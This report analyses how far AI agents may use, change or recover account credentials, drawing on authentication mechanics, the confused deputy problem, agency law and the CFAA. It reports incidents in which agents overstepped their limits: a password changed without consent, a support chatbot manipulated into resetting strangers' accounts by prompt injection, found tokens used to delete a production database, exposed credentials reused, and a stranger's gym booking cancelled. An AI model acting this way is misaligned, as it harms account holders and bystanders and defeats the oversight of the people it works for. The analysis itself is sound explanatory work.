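# Limits on the authority of AI agents to use, change or recover account credentials

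## Accounts, credentials and the meaning of authority

In August 2026 a Meta employee reported that Hatch, an AI agent the company was then testing on its own staff, had changed the password of an account on a health-tracking website. According to Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers*, which takes the case from The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch’ AI Agent Won’t Go Rogue*, the agent had first gone into Gmail, and the employee had not consented to the change. The agent evidently could change the password, but this does not establish that it was entitled to.

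In this report, an AI agent is a language model that can act through means such as tools, a web browser and connections to someone's accounts. Meta released one such agent, Hatch, in the United States on 8 September 2026 under the name Muse. It can work with a person's email, calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home apps, and the person chooses which of them to connect, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*. Each connection lets the agent do more, but how much of that it is authorised to do depends on what people have agreed to. Ordinary account systems have few places to record such agreements because their designers had in mind one person who holds the secrets and operates the account.

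### How an account is controlled

An account is a record that a service keeps for an account holder. The service is the company or body that runs the account and sets its rules, and the account holder is the person or organisation the account belongs to. The service can only check what it receives over the network, so it treats whoever presents the right information as the account holder. A credential is anything that gets its bearer into an account in this way. People who have used the internet for a while hold several kinds, most of which they don't think about.

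The password is the familiar kind of credential. The service stores a scrambled version of it, scrambles whatever someone types in the same way, and lets the person in if the two match. Anyone who learns the password can use it, and copying it leaves no trace.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The service keeps the public key, which a thief cannot use to log in. The private key stays on the account holder's phone or laptop, or in a password manager that copies it between devices. At login the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it once the person has unlocked it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the service checks the signature. The device never sends the private key to the service, and it signs only for the site where the person created the passkey, so a lookalike login page cannot obtain a signature that works on the real site. An agent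 cannot copy a passkey out of an email as it could a password, but it may be able to use one if it operates a password manager that somebody has left unlocked.

Many services ask for a second factor on top of the password. Often this is a one-time code, a short-lived number that the service sends by text message or email or that a phone app generates. This protects the account because the two factors travel by separate routes, so a thief with the password still lacks the phone. An agent that knows the password and reads the mailbox where the codes arrive can supply both factors.

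After a successful login, the service sends the browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser attaches to each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. During the session, which may last hours or weeks, the cookie stands in for both the password and the second factor. A session shows only that somebody logged in earlier from this browser, so cautious services require fresh proof of identity before sensitive steps such as setting a new password.

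Programs that work without a browser usually carry an access token instead of a cookie. Like a cookie, a token gives access to whoever holds it, but it also has a scope, the set of operations it permits. A mail service can issue one token for reading messages and another only for sending them. Tokens tend to expire quickly, and the program often holds a second, longer-lived token that it uses to get new ones until the account holder withdraws permission.

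Finally, there are the recovery email address and phone number, which nobody needs until the password is lost. The service will then send a reset link or a code to one of them, and whoever receives it can choose a new password.

### An ordinary login and an ordinary reset

Suppose a person wants to check last night's sleep data on a health-tracking site, from a laptop they have not used on the site before. A typical login runs as follows.

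1. The person enters an email address and a password.
2. The service finds the account under that address, scrambles the typed password in the same way as the stored one and compares the results.
3. They match, but the laptop is new, so the service sends a one-time code to the person's phone or mailbox.
4. The person types in the code. The service checks that it is the right code, that it has not expired and that nobody has used it already.
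5. The service opens a session and sends the browser a cookie. From here on the cookie does the work.

Now suppose that the same person has forgotten the password.

1. On the login page the person follows the link for a forgotten password and types in the email address. This takes no secret. Anybody who knows the address can get this far.
2. The service generates a long random string, notes when it will expire, and emails a reset link containing it to the address on file.
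3. The person opens the mailbox and follows the link.
4. The service checks that the string is genuine, current and unused, and shows a form for a new password.
5. The person chooses one. The service overwrites the old password and cancels the link. Many services also close all other sessions and send a notice that the password has changed.

A password reset does not use the old password. In its simplest form, it requires only proof that somebody can read a message sent to a particular mailbox, and some services add a second factor because this is rather weak evidence. A login leaves the account unchanged, but a reset shuts out everyone who relied on the old password until they learn the new one. If an agent chose the new password, the account holder may be among those shut out.

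### How an agent gets in

The crudest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. The account holder types it into the chat or leaves it somewhere the agent can read. The agent can then do whatever the password allows the account holder to do, and the service has little basis for telling the two apart. The sure way to take the password back is to change it. The model can also repeat any password it can read. In another of the Hatch tests that Kumari relays, the agent revealed a password stored in a Gmail account set aside for the test.

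A logged-in browser lets an agent use an account without learning the password. The account holder logs in by hand in a browser that the agent also operates, and the session cookie remains. Muse has a browser of this kind. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a dedicated cloud computer that the user and agent share, which holds the data and credentials for every service the user connects. A session does not specify which tasks the agent may perform, so an agent sent to read the sleep data can also open the settings page unless the service requires fresh authentication.

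OAuth, an open standard for letting one program act on an account held elsewhere, was meant to improve on this. The agent's software sends the account holder to the service's own website to log in, so only the service receives the password. The service then shows the program's name and the operations it has requested. If the account holder approves, the service gives the program a short-lived code to exchange for an access token with the agreed scope. The account holder can later revoke the token without changing the password. Kumari expects that users may eventually choose whether an agent can read messages, draft replies or send them. Services can already separate such permissions, and Google's interface for Gmail separates reading from sending. Agent products do not always offer users this choice.

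Scopes specify which operations an agent may perform but not for what purpose, and making them narrower does not change this. A scope that lets an agent read an inbox to summarise it also lets it read the inbox to find a login code, and the mail service cannot distinguish the two uses.

An agent can also have its own account. The account holder can then share a calendar with that account or make it a mailbox delegate. The service's logs show whether the agent or the account holder took each action, and the account holder can end the agent's access by removing its account from the list of those with access. Workplace software often supports this, but many consumer services have no delegate role, so people let agents use their passwords and browser sessions instead.

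These routes differ in how much access they give the agent and how easily the account holder can revoke it. A vault that hides the credential from the model, such as the one Meta has built for Muse, lowers the risk of a leak but does not limit what the agent can do once it is logged in.

### Whose agent it is

Muse works for the account holder. Other agents work for the service, such as a support assistant that answers customers who cannot log in. The support assistant uses the service's own powers over every account it runs, rather than one customer's credentials, and it can do things for which a customer would ordinarily need to be logged in.

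Meta introduced such an assistant in March 2026, partly to help people who had lost access to their accounts. About two months later, attackers persuaded it to reset the credentials of Instagram accounts they did not own, including the dormant page of the Obama White House. Experts interviewed by Reuters for Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) said the assistant did not independently verify identity.

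Meta had authorized the assistant to reset passwords, but not for strangers, so whether it had authority for a particular reset depended on who was asking. When an agent works for the account holder, that person's identity is seldom in doubt, and the uncertainty is about what they agreed to.

### Access, authority and reach

Access is what an agent is technically able to reach or do, and most of it can be read from the settings, such as tokens, scopes and open sessions. Authority is what the agent has permission to do from someone entitled to give it. For most purposes that person is the account holder. It may also be an employer that owns the account, and the service has a say too, since it sets the rules for using the account. Authority depends on what people asked for, what they agreed to and what they could reasonably be taken to have meant, which the settings don't show.

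Access and authority can each exist without the other. An agent with an open session on a travel site can use the booking button even if its user asked only for a list of hotels. Kumari makes the same point about mail, where permission to read messages does not necessarily include permission to send them. Conversely, a user may ask an agent to cancel a subscription at a service that will not let the agent past the login page, so the agent has authority but no access. Disputes nearly always concern agents whose access exceeds their authority.

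Reach, the third term, is wider than access because it covers everything an agent could use its present access to bring about, including through other accounts and the responses of other people and programs. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox has one permission on one account, but its reach may include the health-tracking site if that site will email a reset link to anyone who asks.

The distinction between permission and authority predates AI agents. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a dissertation on how programs that do not trust each other can safely work together, adapts it from an earlier distinction by Bishop and Snyder about how information spreads through a system. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a password file. Bob does not, but he may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever he asks into the file. In Miller's terms, Bob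 has authority without permission, because he can cause the effect by overt and legal means.

Miller's "authority" therefore means reach, and his "permission" is close to access. Neither term concerns entitlement in the everyday sense, and the example doesn't address whether Bob *ought* to be writing to the password file. In the computer-security literature, "authority" means what a program can bring about, while in the debate about agents it means what a program is allowed to do, so readers who move from one to the other may misread it.

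Miller also works out what one can know about reach in advance, and the result is useful for anyone deciding what to connect. Write CP for the permissions that exist now and EA for the effects a program could eventually cause. CP is trivial to list, but a decision that rests on CP alone is unsafe, because the list does not reveal indirect routes. EA is the thing one wants, and nobody can feasibly calculate it, since it depends on how every program along the way will behave. What one can calculate is a set that is certain to contain it. The easy way is to look only at who is connected to whom and assume that everybody along the way will do the worst (TA, for topology). A tighter way is to take into account the behaviour of those parts on which one has good reason to rely (BA, for behaviour). The sets nest:

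EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

An effect that is missing from either TA or BA is also missing from EA, so it is not a concern. But relying on TA means forbidding much that would have been harmless.

For a mailbox, CP is one line on a settings page, "read messages". TA includes every account whose service sends reset links to that mailbox. An account can be removed from that list if its service also requires a passkey that the agent cannot use, because the service reliably enforces that check. The accounts that remain make up BA. Good training and a habit of not resetting passwords do not justify removing any more accounts. Miller had in mind programs whose code can be inspected, whereas a language model's good habits are real but only tendencies. Relying on them as one would rely on a passkey check means calling a bound safe when it is only likely to hold.

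The same ambiguity affects the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. It holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Miller remarks that it is unclear whether this is best read as least permission or least authority, and he thinks the difference is enormous. For an agent that summarises the morning's mail, a read-only token seems to satisfy least permission, but it is far too much under least authority because it may let the agent take over a health account, which the job does not require.

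### The confused deputy

The problem discussed so far is that an agent can do more than its user intended. An agent can also use authority it legitimately holds for the benefit of the wrong person. The standard account of this second problem is *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler (a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. A user could give the compiler the name of a file in which to put debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the billing records. One day a user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler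 passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious remedies and finds them inadequate. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need updating whenever the company added another. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the company granted the licence, which made it wrong without any change to the code itself.

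Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the company that had licensed it, with no way to specify which it was using for a given act. (By authority he means power that the operating system will honour, so roughly access.) Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between two authorities, but this was clumsy because some programs needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would supply a capability for the output file and the company one for the statistics file, and a file name alone would no longer open anything.

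Agents fit this description well. An agent that sorts a person's mail holds that person's token and reads text written by strangers. If it acts on that text, it uses the person's token, so the mail service receives a valid request. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites another publication's description of the incident as a textbook confused deputy. Meta's support assistant could replace email addresses and reset passwords, which ordinary users could not do directly, and the attackers got it to do so by asking. Hardy's remark about the licence also applies to agents. A habit of following up on whatever an email requests may be harmless in an agent that can only draft replies, but not once the user connects a bank account, even though the model hasn't changed.

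Prompt injection is the form of this problem peculiar to language models. It occurs when an agent reads an email, web page or document and wrongly follows text in it as an instruction. This is possible because the user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as one stretch of text, and nothing in the format reliably marks the first as a command and the second as content. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls it a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". In the paper's hypothetical example, a spam message tells Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the sender, and the bot, which has every permission it needs, complies. The experts who spoke to Reuters also classed the Instagram takeovers as prompt injection. That stretches the term a little, since the attackers made their requests directly to the assistant rather than hiding them in something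 it read. An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker, simply by trying too hard to finish a job, and Kumari's account of the changed password mentions no attacker.

### Using, changing, recovering

An agent can take three kinds of action after logging in to an account, and permission for one does not extend to the others. Much of the confusion about what an agent may do with an account comes from treating all three as the same.

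Using a credential means getting into the account and acting in it as it stands. The authority to do this can come with the task. Someone who asks an agent to fetch last night's sleep data from a site, and gives it a login for that site, has plainly agreed to let it log in.

Changing a credential means replacing the password, moving the second factor to another device or setting a new recovery address, and it alters who can get into the account afterwards. An agent that has permission to use a password needs separate permission to replace it, even where the service would allow the change, just as a neighbour who borrows a house key needs the owner's permission to change the locks.

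Recovery means regaining access to an account without its usual credential, by proving ownership in another way. An agent that attempts this is telling the service that the owner has lost the credential and wants to get back in. That is truthful only if the owner has lost it and wants to regain access by this route. The service must also be willing to consider such a claim from an agent.

A credential change and an account recovery can look the same from the outside because both may end in a new password. Kumari's account of the Hatch case gives the order of events (Gmail first, then the new password) but not the method. If the agent was already logged in to the health-tracking site and used its settings page, it changed a credential. If it requested a reset link and retrieved it from the mailbox, it went through account recovery, quite possibly for someone who had never lost the password.

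## Using a login the agent has been given or has found

A user gives an agent the login to an online shop and asks it to reorder the coffee filters they bought in the spring. To do this, the agent must take steps the user didn't list, such as searching the order history, choosing a delivery date and paying. The request implicitly authorizes these steps, but having the login doesn't entitle the agent to do everything the shop lets a customer do. Lawyers have long experience of deciding how far this kind of authority extends, because people have always sent one another on errands with incomplete instructions.

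### What an errand authorises

The law of agency deals with a person or organisation, the "agent", acting for another, the "principal". In the United States the usual reference is the third Restatement of Agency, in which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set down the rules that courts apply. Under section 2.01, as given in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (American Law Institute, 2006), a human agent has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wishes him to act in that way. The belief has to fit what the principal has said or done towards him, so a wish that the principal never expressed in any form gives him no actual authority.

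Under Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) prints with worked examples, an agent's authority covers what the principal directed and also acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call the first express authority and the second implied authority. A driver who agrees to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf without being told to, but may not sell a house.

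The limit is harder to see when the extra act comes bundled with the requested one. In another of the casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for some first-edition gaming books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school and slips in a clause that sends Paul's claims over the old bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to buy books but not to give up Paul's right to a trial over an unrelated matter, so the contract does not bind Paul. The casebook also describes a real case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form. An AI agent that clicks "I accept" on a shopping site may be agreeing to such clauses several times a day.

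Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, illustrate the idea with a principal who tells a human agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. The agent may choose the more expensive carrier if he has reason to think the postal service is unreliable, because the principal left that choice open. If he spends $150, he exceeds his authority and may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

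### Where the analogy strains

An AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Section 1.01 requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and section 3.05 refers to what any "person" may do for another. Kleinberger (2011), an agency-law textbook, states that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary.

For questions about logins, an AI agent's lack of liability matters more than its lack of an agreement. Riedl and Desai note that, unlike software, human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties when they misbehave. The courier who might owe $50 has his own reason to call the principal when the instructions run out. An AI agent has only the caution its developer trained into it or built around it, and when it guesses wrong, the consequences fall on the user, the developer, the service or a bystander.

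Section 2.01 also depends on what the agent believes, and it is unclear what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. Section 2.02 makes this less of an obstacle because it compares the agent's reading of the instructions with the one a reasonable person in the same position would have reached, given the context. One can apply this test to an AI agent's action without settling what went on inside the model. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt expects AI agents to need this kind of interpretation because their instructions, like anyone else's, will be incomplete.

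*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says it is uncertain how established legal doctrines will adapt to AI agents. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) argue against applying agency law to them directly. They would use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and let software engineers find ways to do this other than penalties. That is the sensible way to use sections 2.01 and 2.02 here, because they give a good standard for what a user has granted, whether or not any court would enforce it.

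### From an order history to a colleague's token

If the user in the coffee filter example asks only which filters they bought, that request plainly covers logging in and looking through past orders. Reading the orders changes nothing in the account, but it also shows the agent other purchases, perhaps a prescription or a birthday present. A human agent would have a duty under section 8.05 not to use or pass on such information for his own purposes or a third party's.

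Placing an order spends the user's money and commits them to a contract, so authority to look at an account does not include authority to order from it. The user must also have asked for the order. If they have, implied authority covers small choices such as the delivery slot, but not a monthly subscription that the shop offers at a discount, for the same reason that Adam could not sign away a trial. It is less clear what price the agent may accept. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including taxes and fees, and most people who wanted eggs would expect the agent to ask before paying that much, even if they had set no limit. The agent must also make its choices for the user's benefit. It might find the same item at $450 and $425 and buy the more expensive one because the agent's developer has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did the same would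 breach the duty of loyalty.

Now suppose the shop has run out, and the browser is still logged in to a second shop, where the user bought something last month. The agent can order there without logging in, but the user gave it permission to use a different account. If the user asked for the filters from any shop that has them, the request arguably covers the second shop. If the user named the first shop, the agent would be guessing that another is acceptable, and the user may have had reasons for the choice that the agent does not know about, such as a gift card or a dispute with the other company.

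Access through an old session usually outlasts the authority to use it. Under section 3.09, a human agent's authority ends once he should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to his acting. The end of the task will often be enough to show this, even if the session is still open. Similarly, under section 3.11, a human agent's actual authority can end while outsiders still have good reason to treat him as authorised.

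Suppose instead that the login to the first shop fails, and the agent searches the user's documents and finds a list of passwords, one of which opens the account. The user has done nothing to connect this password with the errand. The agent has some reason to go ahead, since this is the account the user sent it to, but the login may have failed because the user changed the password to keep the agent out. The same doubt arises if the agent fetches a login code from the user's mailbox. The list may also include the password for the user's bank. The request to buy coffee filters does not justify using that password, even if the shop accepts only bank transfers.

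In an office, the agent may find an access token that belongs to a colleague of its user and carries wider permissions than the user has. The user's consent would have settled any doubt about the shops and the password list, but it is not enough here, because the employer grants the token's permissions and the service will record the agent's actions as the colleague's. Even the colleague may be unable to lend the token if the employer issued it for one person's use. The agent therefore needs permission from someone other than its user before it can use the token.

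### Found credentials

A found credential is one that an agent comes across in its work and that nobody with the authority to do so has given it for its current task, no matter how well the owner hid it. A token given to an agent for only one task therefore counts as found when the agent uses it for another.

An agent that opens a file to get a credential it has been given may find others there. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding assistant whose project instructions pointed it to an access token for GitLab, a site where programmers store code. The configuration file that held the token also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business-intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI service. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project without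 the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that running programs can read), which exposed more passwords. NordLayer, which observed these sessions, sells security products and has an interest in alarming stories, but this one is plausible. TechRadar reports that the assistant exposed the other credentials, which is already a harm, but does not report that it logged in with them.

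Having a credential does not give an agent authority to use it. The service accepts the credential from anyone who presents it, so a successful login is not evidence of what the account holder agreed to. Under section 3.01, actual authority comes from something the principal communicates to the agent, but a person who saves a password in a file usually does so for their own use. If possession were enough, a thief would gain authority by stealing a password. An agent that was better at finding credentials would also have authority over more of the user's accounts than a worse one given the same instruction.

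A reasonable objection is that the holder left the credential within reach and wanted the task done. Programmers put tokens in configuration files for the project's programs to use, and a coding agent that asked about every token would be little use. Under Section 2.02, the circumstances count, including where someone keeps a thing. The driver with the package may use a fuel card from the glovebox of the owner's van, because owners leave fuel cards in vans for their drivers, but he may not use a bank card from the owner's desk, even if the tank is empty and the package is late.

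So leaving a credential somewhere can authorize the agent to use it, if people ordinarily leave credentials there for that kind of job. The objection wrongly infers that a user who wants a task done accepts any means of doing it. People want their errands done at a tolerable cost and risk, and they seldom state these limits because a human helper would know them. An act is not "necessary" in the sense of section 2.02 merely because the task would otherwise fail. If the agent can't complete the task with what the user supplied, it can report the failure and ask, which takes the user a minute.

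Neither agency of necessity nor liability for carelessness rescues the objection. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances and does not depend on the principal's consent. The traditional cases are emergencies, such as a ship's master who must sell a rotting cargo before he can reach its owner. A login that fails during a routine job is not such an emergency, particularly when the agent can message the user. Under section 2.05, someone who carelessly lets others believe that a person is acting for them may be liable to a third party who relies on that belief and is harmed as a result. By analogy, this might help a service that accepted a token its owner had carelessly left exposed. The rule would help decide who bears the loss, but it does not give whoever found the token permission to use it.

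### Agents that used what they found

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page records that a coding agent deleted the database and backups while working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the founder, Jer Crane, whose account appears in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Crane says the agent met a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files, found a token with very broad powers and used it.

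The hosting company, Railway, confirms the main points. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the programming interface the agent used made the deletion immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the interface. The two accounts' agreement on how the agent got the token is some evidence that this detail is right, since Crane's faults Railway's security and Abdelwahab's focuses on how agents drift from their instructions.

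The agent exceeded its authority twice, first by using the token and then by deleting the data. Deleting the production database would not have been incidental to the staging job even if PocketOS had given the agent the token for that job. If the agent had only read a log with the token, it would still have used a credential that nobody gave it for that purpose. The PocketOS case is about as favourable to the "within reach" objection as a case could be, since one company owned the token, left it on the machine and wanted the task done. Even so, a reasonable person with a testing problem to fix would not have concluded that the company wanted the agent to do what it did.

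The objection is much weaker in the incidents that OpenAI disclosed, because the credentials belonged to strangers who had not asked for anything. In July 2026, The Decoder reported, the company said the models that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation had also found and used publicly exposed credentials on other services "in a small number of cases". These involved four accounts on four services. The review then grew, and on 25 September, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI said it had notified dozens of outside parties whose systems its models might have affected. The activity it had identified included the use of exposed credentials.

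Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that the number of organisations notified had passed 100 by early October. That figure covers all kinds of unauthorised activity, so it does not show how many cases involved credentials. Researchers outside OpenAI had meanwhile found similar behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), one of them, Kenneth DeGraff, found agents searching the open web for exposed API keys, which let software into online accounts and databases, and then reusing those keys.

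Models have done much the same in tests by Irregular, which runs security evaluations for AI companies. OpenAI reports that in one test a model gained internet access through a misconfiguration, appeared to exploit a basic security flaw in a real website, and found and used credentials to operate the site. Tom's Guide describes a Gemini model that got online in a similar way in May and guessed credentials for the systems of three real companies. Using a guessed password is even further from having permission than using a found one, because the owner did not leave the password anywhere for the agent to find.

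In a hacking exercise, the tester may want the model to use whatever credentials it finds, so a model that does this is not necessarily ignoring its instructions. The incidents show that current models can use a stranger's credential, and sometimes will, when it helps with the task. They don't show how often a shopping or email agent would do so. Even a model that read its instructions correctly could exceed the testers' authority, because they could authorise an attack on a practice target but not on the real companies that the misconfigured tests let the models reach.

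### The gym class

People cannot give an agent authority they do not have themselves. A case that became widely known in August 2026 illustrates this. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, was trying out OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model, in his case Anthropic's Claude, carry out tasks on a computer. He wanted the agent to book gym classes that tended to fill up quickly (The Indian Express, 2026). The agent discovered that the booking software would accept reservations well outside the normal window, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it booked him into classes months beyond the booking limit.

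Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether the software would let it cancel somebody else's reservation by trying it on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the message in which the agent told Bird that he had moved from fourth place to third. He asked it to put the other member back, but it replied that it could not and apologised. Bird then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw. The reports rest largely on Bird's account and the agent's messages to him, and they differ in places. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says that he took first place on the list.

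The agent interpreted its instructions badly by the standard in section 2.02. Bird had asked a question, and even if it is treated as a request, a reasonable person would have taken it to mean watching for cancellations or asking the gym. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency that advises on cyber security, wrote in a notice on 11 August that "the user didn't explicitly approve" the removal and that the agent could not reverse it (ASD, 2026).

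Both points are true, but the first understates the problem, because Bird's explicit approval would not have helped. The place on the waiting list belonged to the other member. That member could give it up, and the gym could presumably take it away under its rules, but Bird could do neither. If he had told the agent to remove the person, he would have shared the blame, and the agent would have had no more authority to do it. The early bookings are a milder case of the same problem, since only the gym could waive its limit on how far ahead members could book.

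The Restatement's test for actual authority does not rule this out, because it concerns what the principal wishes, and a principal can wish for anything. But section 8.09 obliges a human agent to follow the principal's *lawful* instructions, and as Riedl and Desai write, "the principal's authority never supersedes the law". Under section 3.04, an individual can be a principal only if he would have the legal capacity to do the act in person. Capacity here means such things as being of age and of sound mind, so the section does not cover waiting lists, but it reflects the same idea that an agent stands in for the principal and can have no better right than he has. Before an AI agent uses an account to affect someone else, it therefore has to establish both that the user wants the result and that the user is entitled to bring it about. A model that is very good at guessing what its user wants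 still has to establish that the user is entitled to it.

Responsibility is harder to assign than it would be with a human helper. IBTimes UK reports that three offences in Australia's Commonwealth Criminal Code cover conduct of this kind, and that each requires proof that the person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Bird had asked about moving up a list, and the program that found out how to do it cannot be guilty of an offence. No charges have been reported. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law prevents people from escaping liability or the other consequences of their choices by acting through agents. If courts applied that principle to software, the user would be responsible for the other member's lost place even without having wanted that result.

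The limit also applies inside a company. TechRadar describes an employee who wanted an AI assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system. The connection the company had set up for the assistant appeared to block those pages, so the employee asked whether a new API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. The decision about what the assistant could read was still the company's to make, even though nobody had found or stolen a credential and the assistant did what its user wanted. An employee's permission to open a page does not include permission to give a program access to it.

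## When the service refuses the agent

In September 2026, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a popup saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had accepted as customers. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse and that Meta had declined. These users had chosen the agent and told it what to buy, but Amazon had not agreed to let it use the site.

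Two parties can set conditions on the use of an account. The account holder decides how to spend the money and who may see the orders, while the service owns the computers and sets the terms for using them. A shopper cannot waive Amazon's terms, just as Andrew Bird could not waive the gym's booking limit. Some of these terms may be unfair, and breaking one is not necessarily hacking. American courts have still had to treat the question mostly as one of hacking, because the main federal anti-hacking statute depends on "authorization" but does not define the word.

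### Two ways of breaking in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". The victim can also sue. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) lists what a company must prove, including a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The statute applies to any computer used in interstate commerce, which in practice means nearly everything online. "Access" here means actually entering a computer or part of one, so a person who could enter but never does has not accessed anything.

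In the CFAA, "without authorization" describes an outsider who has no permission to enter, while "exceeds authorized access" describes an insider who goes somewhere closed to him. The Supreme Court settled the meaning of the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database in return for money, although the rules allowed him to use it only for police work. The court held that he had not violated the CFAA. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) summarises the holding, a person exceeds authorised access by taking information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him. Looking at permitted information for an improper purpose does not count.

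An agent that is allowed to read a mailbox to summarise it, but looks for a login code instead, would badly overstep its authority but probably not exceed authorised access under the CFAA. The statute is a poor guide to what an account holder has allowed because it has more to do with what the service has allowed. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* describes the test from *Van Buren* as whether the gates are up (open) or down (closed). The court left open whether a contract term can close a gate or only a technical barrier can.

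*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer to the situation of an AI agent. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social networks in one place. Its users let it into their Facebook accounts, and in 2008 it ran a promotion that sent messages to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told the company in writing to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures switched to other addresses and continued.

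The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission may have been enough at first but was not enough after Facebook's letter. The judges imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can keep him out of the building even though the friend has let him have the jewellery in the box. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

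### Amazon and the Comet browser

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser runs on the user's machine and exchanges data with Amazon as any browser would.

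In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) alleges that Perplexity had agreed a year earlier to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached terms. According to the letter, Amazon found Perplexity's Comet browser there anyway in August 2025, identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it. These are one side's allegations, but if they are right, Perplexity's conduct clearly resembles that in *Power Ventures*, which Kaba cites. Amazon sued in November.

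Perplexity replied that its own computers had never accessed Amazon's. It argued that Amazon sent pages to the user's browser, and that what the Assistant did with them was no different in kind from a browser filling in a saved address. Amazon countered that Perplexity's servers were directing the Assistant's movements through the shop, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's. Someone who only suggests what a shopper should click has not accessed the shop's computers. It is less clear whether the same is true of someone who does the clicking, as the Assistant does.

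In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, this was the first extension of *Power Ventures* to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the later hearing, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then went in. He added that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

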